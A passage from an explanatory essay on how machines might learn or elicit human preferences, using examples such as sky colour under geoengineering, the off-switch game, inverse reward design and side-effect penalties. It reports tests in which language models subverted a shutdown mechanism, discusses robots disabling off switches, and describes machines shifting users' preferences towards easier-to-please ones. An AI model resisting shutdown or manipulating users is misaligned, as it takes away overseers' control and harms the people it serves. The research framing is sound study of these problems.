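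| What the predictor tries to get right | No-regret learner | Converging Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Her best option | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| Her choice probabilities | Proved impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The reward of every option | Proved impossible in general | Proved possible, once she has tried everything |

The conjecture for the stateless case is that some method keeps the total KL divergence to the order of β√(*NT*), where *N* is the number of options. A similar conjecture covers changing situations. If they are true, the guarantee for the best option, which is also unproved, follows. The predictor can recover all the rewards, and once every reward estimate is within some distance of the truth, choosing the top-ranked option gives her a reward at most twice that distance below the best available. The conjectures would add a guarantee that applies before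 she has tried everything and doesn't get worse when she rarely picks an option.

### Recovering what she believes

An observer could try to learn her current beliefs about what she likes instead of her true tastes. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, argue that her beliefs drive her behaviour while she is learning, and that without further information they are the only thing about rewards that an observer can learn from her actions. Their method estimates the probability of each choice and uses it to infer how much better she thinks one option is than another. For horror, the method could at best recover how much she expects to dislike it.

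Even this works only while she is still exploring, because once she has nearly settled, very different beliefs lead to almost the same behaviour. If she makes a Boltzmann choice between two genres and picks thrillers 50 per cent of the time, mistaking this for 51 per cent changes the estimated gap in how much she expects to like them by 0.04. Mistaking 98 per cent for 99 per cent changes it by 0.70.

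The observer also needs many choices to estimate the probabilities. In one set of simulations, Petriconi and colleagues used 20,000 choices in total and kept the learner's probabilities fixed for batches of 500 to 2,000. A person who watched a film every night would need almost 55 years to make that many choices, and would have to go more than a year at a time without learning from them.

### Careers, durian and other things people may never try

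Both models in the 2026 paper require the person to learn well eventually, so the theorems do not cover Russell's Harriet, who avoids durian although she would find it sublime. She loses the same amount each time she chooses a different dessert, so her regret grows in proportion to the number of desserts. Her estimates don't converge either, because only tasting durian would correct them. A predictor that copied her last choice would never offer her durian.

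The Boltzmann model rules out this case by assuming that every option has some chance of being chosen at every step, but that chance can be tiny. If someone believes that durian is worth 5 less to her than her favourite dessert, and β is 1, she will choose it less than 0.7 per cent of the time. On average it would take her at least 148 desserts to try it, and the guarantee would not begin until then. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be of little use when there are very many options. For example, a streaming service has thousands of films, and most people will never watch most of them.

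Some choices come up only once. The school leaver who has to choose between mining and librarianship can't try each job forty times. With rewards between 0 and 1, a person can lose at most 1 on a single choice, so a bound of 1 + f(1) is uninformative. If f(T) is √*T*, the bound is still only slightly useful after three choices, at 2.7 out of a possible 3. It falls to 11 out of 100 after 100 choices, but people don't choose a career that many times.

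She also cannot change jobs as easily as she can change films. In these models, a person can pick any option at the next step, whatever she picked before. A miner of forty may have a mortgage and no training as a librarian, so her staying is weak evidence that she likes mining. Small, frequent choices, such as whether she reads during her breaks, are only indirect evidence of whether she would like working in a library, and what an observer infers from them depends on the observer's prior, as with guesses about the sky.

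The models also hold her true rewards fixed, so they don't apply if trying thrillers gives her a taste for them. And people never reach the point of having tried everything, because some things, such as a green sky, aren't options for anyone.

Horror is different, because she could watch a horror film tonight. Until she does, an observer should be either 70 per cent sure or practically certain that she dislikes horror, depending on whether she has ever seen a horror film. Her viewing history may not show whether she has, since she could have seen one at a cinema years ago, but she could probably answer at once if someone asked.

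## Can questions bring unspoken preferences to light?

A question can show whether the film watcher has ever seen a horror film, but it can also be about an option people have never had, such as a sky of another colour. Economists have asked the public about such options for decades, because governments and courts sometimes need to know how much people value things that nobody buys or sells.

Their usual method is contingent valuation, a survey in which researchers describe a change and ask people how much they would pay for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*, the researchers set up an imaginary market or referendum, and the proposed payment is typically higher prices or taxes.

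Economists want to know the most a person would pay for an improvement, or the least she would accept as compensation for a loss. *Contingent Valuation*, a review of the method's controversies, notes that the appropriate measure depends on who has a right to the thing being valued. If people have a right to a blue sky, researchers should ask what payment they would accept for losing it, and if not, what they would pay to keep it.

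### Putting a price on a clear view

Economists have often used the method to value clear air in American national parks. In 1977 Congress set a national goal of preventing and clearing human-caused haze in major parks and wilderness areas, so officials needed to estimate what a clearer view was worth. In *Conceptual and Statistical Issues in Contingent Valuation*, Levy, Hammitt and colleagues (1995) examined two surveys about the Grand Canyon, where a coal-fired power plant was thought to be adding to the winter haze.

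People may care about the view in a park even if they never visit. A US Environmental Protection Agency report (EPA, 1990) describes a mail survey that asked people how much preserving visibility in the parks was worth to them. According to an EPA memorandum, the agency later proposed using such research to value the clearer air that new limits on ozone and fine particles would bring.

*Valuing shifts in the distribution of visibility in national parks* (2016) found that survey respondents would pay about $120 a year in the Southeast, and about $80 in the Southwest, for programmes that removed the haziest fifth of days. They also valued removing a hazy day more than adding a clear one. Few visitors would volunteer that comparison if asked what they wanted from a park, so the survey may have brought an unspoken preference to light.

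Haze is an easier subject than a green sky because almost everyone has seen both clear and hazy days. Eiswerth, Mullen and Yang (2026) relied on similar experience in studying a park's night sky. They asked how visits would change if the sky were brighter, using levels of brightness based on where the visitors lived. A visitor from the suburbs, for example, didn't have to imagine a suburban night sky because she had already seen one. The researchers estimated that the park would lose about 3 per cent of its value to visitors if its night sky matched an average rural area, 23 to 24 per cent if it matched a suburb, and 42 to 44 per cent if it matched a city.

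Where people do have to imagine the change, researchers can show them pictures. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Choice experiment survey to estimate the economic value of visibility improvement* used digitally altered photographs. But the mention of money can mislead people. National Parks Traveler reported that the official notice of one visibility survey looked at first like a plan to charge visitors for clean air. A respondent who suspected this might say in protest that she would pay nothing, even if she valued the view.

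### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people at shopping malls what they would pay for a plan to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil. They told one group that the plan would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That is 4 cents a bird for the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent for the third.

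Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, asked some people to value better preparation for disasters and others to value only the rescue equipment and personnel that formed part of it. People offered about as much for the part as for the whole. Kahneman and Knetsch suggested that respondents were buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause. If so, a small cause might provide nearly as much of it as a large one.

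Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, gave people one-sentence descriptions of public problems and of ways to deal with them. Some people said how much they would contribute, while others rated their opinion of the plan or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The measures ranked the problems in much the same order. This suggests that people were partly using dollar amounts to express how strongly they felt about each problem.

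Defenders of the method have answers to these objections. The bird questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so someone who paid attention to the percentages might reasonably have thought that the three plans did about the same amount of good. In *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, Nickerson (1995) argued that Kahneman and Knetsch used one name for two different effects in their first study.

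*Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a review by the economist Richard Carson, similarly separates the effects that violate economic theory from those the theory predicts. For example, a household that has just paid to protect one lake has less money left, so it can sensibly offer less for a second lake than it would have offered for that lake alone. Carson also reviewed the formal tests and argued that well-designed surveys usually find people willing to pay more for a larger amount of a good.

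Money was at stake on both sides. Carson notes in his review that Desvousges and Kahneman were among those who testified for oil and chemical companies before a government panel on the method. Carson himself had worked on the survey that assessed the harm from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*). The argument has continued since. Whitehead (2024) conceded one mistake in his criticism of a later study by Desvousges's group, but said that correcting it left his conclusions unchanged and that most of his other supposed mistakes were standard practice.

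The defence refutes the claim that people always ignore quantity, but a survey can still contain errors that don't show in the answers. Researchers working on a 2003 haze survey discovered that a 1988 survey had been wrong about how much change in visibility its respondents were valuing. Correcting the mistake lowered the estimated value of each unit of clear air. An observer can therefore be fairly confident from such surveys that people prefer a clear view to a hazy one, but should be much less confident about how much they would pay for it.

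### A whiter sky

Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by adding sulphur compounds to the stratosphere, where they would form tiny particles that reflect sunlight, as they do after a large volcanic eruption. The particles would also affect how the sky looks. Kravitz, MacMartin and Caldeira (2012), in *Geoengineering*, modelled a 2 per cent reduction in the sunlight reaching the ground, roughly enough to offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

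The sky is blue because air scatters blue light much more than red. The particles would scatter the colours more evenly. In the simulations, the sky became three to five times brighter. Its dominant wavelength shifted by no more than 8 nanometres and remained blue, but the ratio of white light to blue at least doubled, and for some particle sizes it rose about tenfold. The sky would be a paler blue, much like that over a city on a day of average pollution, and sunsets would look like those after a volcanic eruption. Kravitz told Scientific American that New Yorkers might not notice the change but people in the mountains might.

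Lemon, Keith and Albers (2024), in *Under a not so white sky*, expected a less noticeable change. They allowed for the haze people already live under, and compared the simulated colour changes with the smallest differences people can detect. With about half as much cooling as in the earlier simulations, roughly half of the world's population would be unable to detect the whitening when the sun was high. Nearly everyone else would need colour samples for comparison to notice it. Changes around twilight would be easier to see.

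In *Volcanic eruptions alter sky colours in a geoengineered world*, Lange, Quaglia and colleagues (2026) simulated an eruption in a world already using this method of cooling. They knew of no other studies of the subject. Their simulation produced vivid purple light and an unusual greenish colour at twilight, so people might really see a greenish sky, at least for part of an evening.

Kravitz and colleagues suggested studying how the public would perceive a whiter sky, but no survey seems to have isolated that question. Researchers have mostly asked about solar radiation management as a whole, starting with *Public understanding of solar radiation management* (Mercer, Keith and Sharp, 2011), which surveyed 3,105 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. In a US survey, Buck et al. (2025) found more opposition than support even for research. In Britain, YouGov's *Dimming the sun, brightening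 clouds, planting forests* found that 18 per cent would support sunshades in space and 42 per cent would not, and that adding particles to the stratosphere was similarly unpopular.

The Centre for Future Generations' *What Europeans think about solar radiation modification* reports that as many as two-thirds of people in some European surveys had not heard of the technology. In another study, described in Peace Magazine's *How People View Geoengineering*, only about 20 per cent of respondents already knew of any such climate technology, so the researchers gave everyone a short description to read first. Respondents' answers may depend a good deal on what the description mentioned.

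Opposition to the technology is also poor evidence of how people feel about the sky's colour. People might oppose it because they fear it would disrupt rainfall or because they distrust whoever would control it. In the US survey, a fifth of respondents thought it at least partly true that their government was already putting chemicals into the air to cool the planet, and nearly half were unsure. People who believe this may think they have lived under a treated sky for years.

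Lemon and colleagues' result suggests a more useful question, which is whether people would still pay to prevent the whitening if they were told it would be too faint for them to see. Those who would must object to the change itself, or to something else about the plan, rather than to how the sky looks. A separate group could compare pale and deep blue skies without being told what caused the difference. Using both groups would help to distinguish minding that the sky has changed from disliking its new colour, two responses that Russell's remarks combine. The second group should look at real skies if possible, because Kravitz and colleagues warn that colours on a screen depend on the screen and look different out of context.

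Such a survey could show which way people lean and why, but not how they would feel after ten years under the new sky. The amounts people said they would pay would also be hard to interpret if they offered as much to prevent a slight whitening as a strong one.

### Letting a machine ask the questions

Survey writers have to know what to ask about, so they can easily miss a preference that neither they nor their respondents have thought of. A language model can make up new questions in response to what someone has just said. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested whether this reveals more about people's preferences than asking them to describe what they want.

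The researchers recruited 388 people, and each spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4, then a leading model, interviewed some groups with open-ended questions, some with yes-or-no questions, and some by inventing specific cases for them to judge. In a comparison group, people wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. For the articles, two more comparison groups judged real articles that the researchers had picked either at random or to cover a wide range of topics.

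Afterwards, everyone judged a new set of cases. GPT-4 estimated the probability that each person would say yes to each case, based on what they had said or written earlier. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers measured how much and how quickly this score improved on the score GPT-4 got without any information about the person.

Interviews improved the predictions on all three subjects, though for email addresses only the invented cases gave a statistically significant gain. Predictions based on yes-or-no questions beat those based on written paragraphs for every subject, but the bread study was too small to confirm the difference. For the articles, interviews also did significantly better than having people judge real examples. People generally found interviews no more tiring than writing a paragraph, and often less tiring.

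Predictions about email addresses were slightly less accurate with the written paragraphs than with no information at all. The difference may have been chance, but one participant had written that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one that ended in ".edu". He had probably never thought about universities. Asking him about a single invented ".edu" address could have corrected his rule, which is an advantage of asking about cases instead of asking for rules.

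Participants also said the interviews raised considerations they had not anticipated. In one, GPT-4 described someone who steals bread from a large corporation to feed his family. The participant replied that this was probably fine, but that stealing it to get back at the corporation would be a problem. The participant might never have mentioned motive if writing a paragraph unaided. But it is hard to tell whether he had always thought motive mattered or made the distinction up on reading the case.

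High prediction scores cannot show whether an interview uncovered a preference or created one. If an interview gives someone a new opinion and she applies it to the test cases a few minutes later, the transcript will predict her answers very well, perhaps better than if the interview had only uncovered a vague preference she already had. Current models are several generations newer than GPT-4 and may ask better questions, but that would not remove this difficulty.

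Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph, and found no shift. This suggests that the interviews did not push people in one general direction. But they could have led one person to approve of a theft and another to condemn it, leaving the share unchanged. Writing a paragraph can also make people form opinions, so the comparison group's preferences may have changed too.

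An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, discuss assistants that act without waiting for a request. They mention one system, FAMER, that treats some of a user's desires as unknown and talks to the user to learn them, but does not track where its evidence came from. They propose that an assistant choose its question according to what information it lacks. For example, if a home assistant's only reason to close the blinds on a sunny afternoon is that most people like them closed, it should ask whether this user usually does. If it knows her habits but not what she is doing, it should ask whether she is working at her screen.

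They also recognise that someone may have no fixed preference between two options. More questions would not then produce a more stable answer, so the assistant should stop asking and perhaps alternate between the options. Their paper is a proposal and includes no experiment with users. An assistant would also find the proposal hard to apply to a whiter sky, because it would have no past reactions to start from, either the user's or anyone else's.

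### Features that nobody named

Another approach is to collect many choices and look for patterns that the people who made them never mentioned. Researchers have done this with the human comparisons that developers use to train language models.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for turning such data into a short, readable list of principles, or constitution, that would explain the choices. Language models then apply the principles to the pairs of answers to test how well they reproduce people's choices. Developers can read the list to look for biases. If "choose the longer answer" reproduces many of the choices, for example, raters may have been rewarding length without meaning to.

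This approach depends on a model being able to put the right principle into words. Sparse autoencoders start instead from the list of numbers by which a language model represents a text. As *Position* (2025) explains, a sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as another, often longer one in which only a few entries differ from zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. In one version, training minimises:

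(error in rebuilding the original)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the new entries)

The second term discourages the autoencoder from using many entries at once, and λ sets how strongly. Each entry then tends to respond to a single recognisable feature of the text, such as an apology or computer code. Researchers do not have to choose the features in advance. They read the texts that activate an entry most strongly, or have a language model read them, and name the entry. They can then check whether people tend to choose answers with that feature.

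*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports one feature for step-by-step analysis and another for ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, both associated with the answers people preferred. *SparseRM* (2025) applied a similar method to questions that test truthfulness, and four of the ten most prominent features it found concerned whether a statement was correct. Most people could have said that they prefer careful and truthful answers, so these features suggest that the method works but reveal little about its users.

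In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to seven collections of human choices. Reddit users favoured informality and jokes, while raters in two other collections marked both down. On a public website where people choose between answers from two models, users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Few of them would probably have listed toxic content as something they wanted from an AI system.

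This doesn't show that they had a hidden preference for toxic content, since a voter may simply have been annoyed at getting no answer. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, these methods would have found that shoppers favoured the stockings furthest to the right, although nobody thinks the shoppers wanted stockings because of their position on the table. The methods find features that go with people's choices, including features that people would think it a mistake to be swayed by if they knew about them.

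Features also tend to occur together. If funny answers are usually short as well, people who seem to like jokes may only like short answers. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) uses a technique that lets researchers turn a feature up or down inside a language model to change what it writes. Researchers could try to use this technique to produce two answers that differ in humour but not in length or content, and ask people to choose between them. As with the blue sky, they would still learn nothing from people's choices about a feature that never differs between the answers.

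The obvious next step is to ask people about the method's findings. *From Weights to Words* (2026) is about putting a preference model's inferences into ordinary language so that users can edit them. A user could then read that she seems to prefer cautious answers and correct this if it is wrong. But the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people might not catch the errors, since most of Wu's participants justified an answer they had rejected. Researchers could test this by mixing some false descriptions in with the model's own. If users accepted both kinds equally often, their agreement would not be evidence that a description was correct.

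### Reminding people, or giving them an opinion

Suppose a self-driving car asks a passenger whether she minds it braking late at junctions, and she says she does. She may have tensed up at junctions for years without putting it into words, in which case the question reminded her of something she already cared about. Or she may not have minded until the question made late braking sound dangerous. She would give the same answer either way, and would be just as satisfied when the car began to brake earlier.

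The best evidence that a question revealed a preference, rather than created it, is behaviour from before the question was asked. If the car's records show that she used to reach for the handle or complain whenever it braked late, the question cannot have caused that behaviour. In a study, researchers could collect records of people's past behaviour, keep them from the interviewer, and then check whether the answers fit them. For the articles in Li and colleagues' study, researchers could compare what people said they liked with what those people had read in the previous year.

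A second test is to assign passengers at random to different wordings of the question. One group might hear about the comfort of gentle braking, and another about the time that late braking saves. If 70 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second want the car to brake earlier, the answer must depend on the wording for at least 20 per cent of people. The figure could be as high as 80 per cent, if half of all passengers would want earlier braking only after the first question and another 30 per cent only after the second. Asking the same people both questions, some months apart, would narrow the range, though some would remember their first answer and try to be consistent.

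Researchers also need a control group of passengers they don't interview. All the passengers could later choose their braking setting from a menu, without any reminder of the interview.

| Evidence | If the question reminded her | If the question produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Her behaviour before the interview | Fits her answer | Has no connection with it |
| Her answer to the opposite wording | Stays the same | Often changes |
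| Her choice of setting months later | Fits her answer | May fit it, if she remembers what she said |

The last row is the weakest evidence. Passengers who had answered questions might choose earlier braking more often than those who had not, but reminding people of a setting they would otherwise have overlooked could have the same effect. A single interview could also uncover a person's mild dislike of late braking and turn it into a strong one.

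People have no past behaviour that shows how they feel about a whiter sky. But large eruptions also whiten the sky, as Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. Researchers could ask one group now how they would feel about a whiter sky, and ask a second group nothing until the next such eruption. If both groups then reacted the same way on average, asking in advance probably did little to shape their reactions. If the first group's answers also predicted which of them would mind, the answers reflected a real preference. This would be a mild test, because nearly all the skies that Kravitz and colleagues simulated for a 2 per cent reduction in sunlight were whiter than Pinatubo's.

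## What should a machine do when neither it nor the person knows?

When a machine doesn't know what someone wants, it can ask. Russell points out in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* that frequent-flyer programmes already ask customers which seats they prefer, and he wants to extend this principle to everything. A traveller can answer a question about seats, but she may not know whether to let a machine change the colour of the sky.

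### Why an uncertain machine would let people switch it off

The standard argument for asking comes from a simple game in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action, and its only goal is to do what is best for one person. It can act at once, perhaps after disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can tell the person its plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off.

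A robot that was certain what the action was worth to her would gain nothing by waiting, and would do worse by her if she then made a mistake. An uncertain robot has a reason to wait, provided that she chooses well. If she lets it go ahead, the action must be good for her, and if she switches it off, the action must have been bad. Compared with the better of its other two options, the robot gains:

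gain = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

Here U is what the action is worth to her. The left term is the good the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the right term is the harm it would risk by acting at once.

Suppose a machine has a plan worth 5 that would also change the colour of the sky. There is a 70 per cent chance that the change would cost people nothing and a 30 per cent chance that it would cost them 20, which would leave them 15 worse off overall. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is:

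0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−15) = −1

Doing nothing is worth 0, so that is better than acting. But if the machine can ask someone who knows whether people would mind, it goes ahead only when the change is harmless:

0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5

The formula gives the same answer, because 3.5 is smaller than 0.3 × 15 = 4.5.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for a robot that learns from preferences a person has communicated to it. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* cites tests in which several leading language models of 2025, which lacked this sort of design, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

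### When the person can only guess

The whole gain of 3.5 comes from what the person knows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly assumes that the human knows the value of the action and the robot does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person cannot write her preferences down correctly but can still recognise a bad plan.

Now suppose the person doesn't know whether people would like a new sky, and says yes half the time whatever the truth is. If the machine does what she says, the expected value is half of −1, or −0.5. It would do better to ignore her answer and do nothing, so asking her doesn't help.

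Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a formula that shows why. If the robot's beliefs about the value of its action follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is:

gain = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how much more likely she is to approve as the action gets better for her. A correction is any case where she overrides the robot's own choice. If her answers don't depend on the action's real value, the slope is zero, and only the loss from random corrections remains. Making the robot more uncertain doesn't help, because its uncertainty, σ², is multiplied by the slope.

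They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. It can ignore the toddler because it knows that its job is to drive safely to the school. In the case of the sky, the machine doesn't know better than the person.

Most people would do somewhat better than chance. If the person gives the right answer with probability *q*, whether or not the change is harmful, then following her advice is worth:

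0.7 × q × 5 − 0.3 × (1 − q) × 15 = 8q − 4.5

This is above zero only if she is right more than about 56 per cent of the time. If she is right 70 per cent of the time, it is worth 1.1.

The machine could also try out the change. Suppose a trial reduces the total value by 1, shows for certain whether people mind the change, and leaves no trace if the machine reverses it. The trial is then worth 3.5 − 1 = 2.5.

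| What the machine does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | −1 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Asks someone who can only guess | 0 |
| Asks someone who is right 70% of the time | 1.1 |
| Runs a reversible trial | 2.5 |
| Asks someone who knows | 3.5 |

The person's opinion would be worth as much as the trial only if she were right at least 87.5 per cent of the time. Studies of affective forecasting give little reason to expect that accuracy about something nobody has experienced.

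But the figure for the trial holds only if the trial can be reversed. If a bad outcome left lasting harm of 5, the trial would be worth only 1, and if the harm were more than about 8.3, the machine should not run it. A trial may also need to last for years before people know how they feel.

Theory doesn't yet cover the case in which neither the machine nor the person knows what she prefers. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives methods by which a person and an assistant can learn to work together over many rounds. Over time, these methods guarantee about 63 per cent of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No fast method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. However, the person sees her own preference in every round, and the assistant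 doesn't.

### Planning for the worst case

If nobody can give a useful answer, the machine could avoid whatever it doesn't understand. This is the idea behind inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested on the robot whose designer forgot about lava.

The robot treats the reward function it received as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as a definition of it. It assumes that she probably chose instructions that work well in the places she had in mind. If w̃ stands for the weights she wrote down and w\* for the weights that she really meant, then:

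P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β × true value, under w\*, of what a robot following w̃ does in the training environment)

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer w\* from w̃. She could have written the same instructions whether or not she hated lava, so the robot has to allow for both.

The robot also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. If it only averaged over the possible reward functions, it would behave exactly like a robot that was certain of the average. The researchers therefore had it sample plausible reward functions and choose the path whose lowest reward across the sample was highest. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on the method, describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions.

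In the tests, the cautious robot mostly went round the lava, because there was usually another way to the target. A machine with a climate plan should look for another way too. A different plan that was worth 3 and did not affect the sky would be better than the trial.

However, planning for the worst case can make a machine reject plans that are probably good. If the chance that people would mind a new sky were 1 per cent instead of 30, the plan would be worth 4.8 on average. A machine that judged it by the worst plausible case would still value it at −15 and refuse. It would refuse even if people were very likely to love the new colour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. They expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. She could easily tell the robot that gold is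 welcome, but she would not know whether people would enjoy a green sky.

The method also needs a reference point, because a reward is only good or bad compared with something. If the robot compares every path with staying where it is, it will tend to stay put when very uncertain. In the tests, it did best when it compared paths with the mix of terrain the designer had trained it on. For a machine that could change the colour of the sky, either reference point would be a world with a blue sky.

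### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to charge the machine for every change it makes, so that nobody has to list the changes to avoid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe such schemes with one formula:

total reward = task reward − λ × distance from a baseline

The baseline is a state of the world to compare with, and λ sets how much distance from it matters. With a suitable λ, a robot crossing a room will walk round a vase, since the detour reduces its reward very little. A robot making an omelette will still break the eggs, because it can't get the reward for an omelette without breaking them.

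If the machine's baseline is the world as it was when the machine started, which is the obvious choice, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one simulation, a robot in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it. Such a machine would also have a reason to prevent changes to the sky that people had chosen for themselves.

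A different baseline is the world as it would be if the machine had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere with lunch, but it creates another problem. In a second simulation, a robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, where it would have broken. The robot then put the vase back on the belt, because that restored the outcome that would have occurred if it had done nothing. Similarly, a machine that earned a reward for cooling the planet might afterwards let it warm up again.

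Krakovna and colleagues avoid both faults by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. They also project the effects of both options into the future, so that the machine is still penalised for an action whose damage comes later.

The distance needs care as well. If it depends only on whether the machine could get back to the baseline, then breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead measures how much harder the action has made it, on average, to reach every possible state of the world. *Attainable utility preservation* measures how much the action changes the machine's ability to achieve a range of other goals:

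penalty = sum over the other goals of |what the machine could achieve after acting − what it could achieve after doing nothing|

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents with a penalty of this kind avoided side effects in simple environments even when a computer had picked the other goals at random. This is promising for unknown preferences because designers would not need to identify them in advance. The machine would keep its ability to serve many possible goals, which might include the ones that people turn out to have.

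But the penalty depends on the size of a change, not on whether people would like it. In the sky example, a penalty of 6 would stop a plan worth 5 even if everyone would love the new colour, and a penalty of 4 would allow it even if everyone would hate it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation penalises any change in what the machine could achieve, including improvements. Someone also has to choose λ, and a larger λ makes the machine more cautious about everything.

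A town might have had thick haze for so long that nobody there remembers a clear day. The residents have never asked for a blue sky and might not say they wanted one, but they might be delighted if the haze cleared. A machine with a large penalty for side effects would leave the haze where it was. Both such a penalty and inverse reward design protect whatever already exists, which is a good rule only if people mostly like what exists.

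### Proposals that people can judge

Instead of avoiding change, a machine could propose it in a form that people are able to assess. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study assistants that suggest changes to a piece of work, such as a program or a design, which the user can accept or reject. A user may reject an excellent suggestion because checking it would take too much effort. In their model, the probability that she accepts is:

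P(accept) = 1 / [1 + e^(−κ(ΔV − ρg(d)))]

ΔV is how much better the proposal is for her than what she has now. The distance *d* is how much the proposal differs from what she has, and g(d) is how hard that difference makes it to evaluate. ρ measures how much this difficulty puts her off, and κ measures how decisively she responds. She may reject a proposal because she dislikes it or because the effort of evaluating it puts her off, so an assistant that always took rejection for dislike would misunderstand her.

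In one illustration, the benefit of a proposal equals its distance and the difficulty is the distance squared, with κ at 1 and ρ at 0.5. She would accept a proposal at distance 2 half the time. The assistant would learn most about ρ from one at a distance of about 3, which she would accept less than 20 per cent of the time. So an assistant that only suggests things she will probably accept is slow to learn how much she can cope with. Zhu and colleagues built a planner that takes this into account by looking two steps ahead. It beat simpler methods in simulations where the effort of evaluation was the main obstacle, but they didn't test it on people.

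Smaller proposals are easier to judge, which helps when someone is checking a program, but they also make it easier to get a large change accepted. With the same figures, she would accept a single change of distance 4 only about 2 per cent of the time, but each of four steps of distance 1 about 62 per cent of the time. An assistant that could propose rejected steps again would eventually get her to the same place. A machine could likewise change the sky by amounts too small for anyone to object to, without anyone having judged the result as a whole.

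The model also assumes that her answer depends on the true benefit to her, even if she finds it hard to assess. But some people may have no ranking of the options at all. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers a person choosing between two options she can't compare. She may choose at random, and reverse her choice the next time. A robot that assumes she can always rank the options will take this for irrationality and have less reason to defer to her, so the paper drops that assumption.

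Suppose a woman chooses a green sky in half of the surveys she answers and a blue one in the rest. A machine that assumed she had a complete ranking would conclude that she liked the two about equally, so a small bonus, such as slightly cheaper electricity, would be enough to justify green. If she really can't compare them, the bonus doesn't justify green. A machine that let her answer "I can't compare these" would at least not mistake her for someone who doesn't mind which she gets.

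### Making people easier to please

A machine can also get a favourable answer by changing the people who give it. In the introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Robert Wiblin, describes how this might happen on a video website. Software that maximises viewing time may do so by pushing users towards stronger opinions, because people with strong opinions are easier to predict. He acknowledges that nobody can be sure how much damage this has done.

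*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a machine shows them to him anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. He rates the first time at −100 and each later time at +100. The total after three steps is +100, so a machine that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

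Going by what Bob wanted at the start is not necessarily safer. If he was already a believer when the machine learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would bring him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A machine that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable.

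They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| What the machine goes by | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Her judgement at the end | Nothing she wanted earlier counts |
| Her judgement at the start | She may be stuck with it, or suffer for it later |
| The judgements she would have come to without the machine | The machine can't help her to improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
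| Her judgement at each moment, as long as the machine doesn't alter how her preferences develop | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Her immediate judgement of the next step | Clickbait still pays |
| One set of preferences that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

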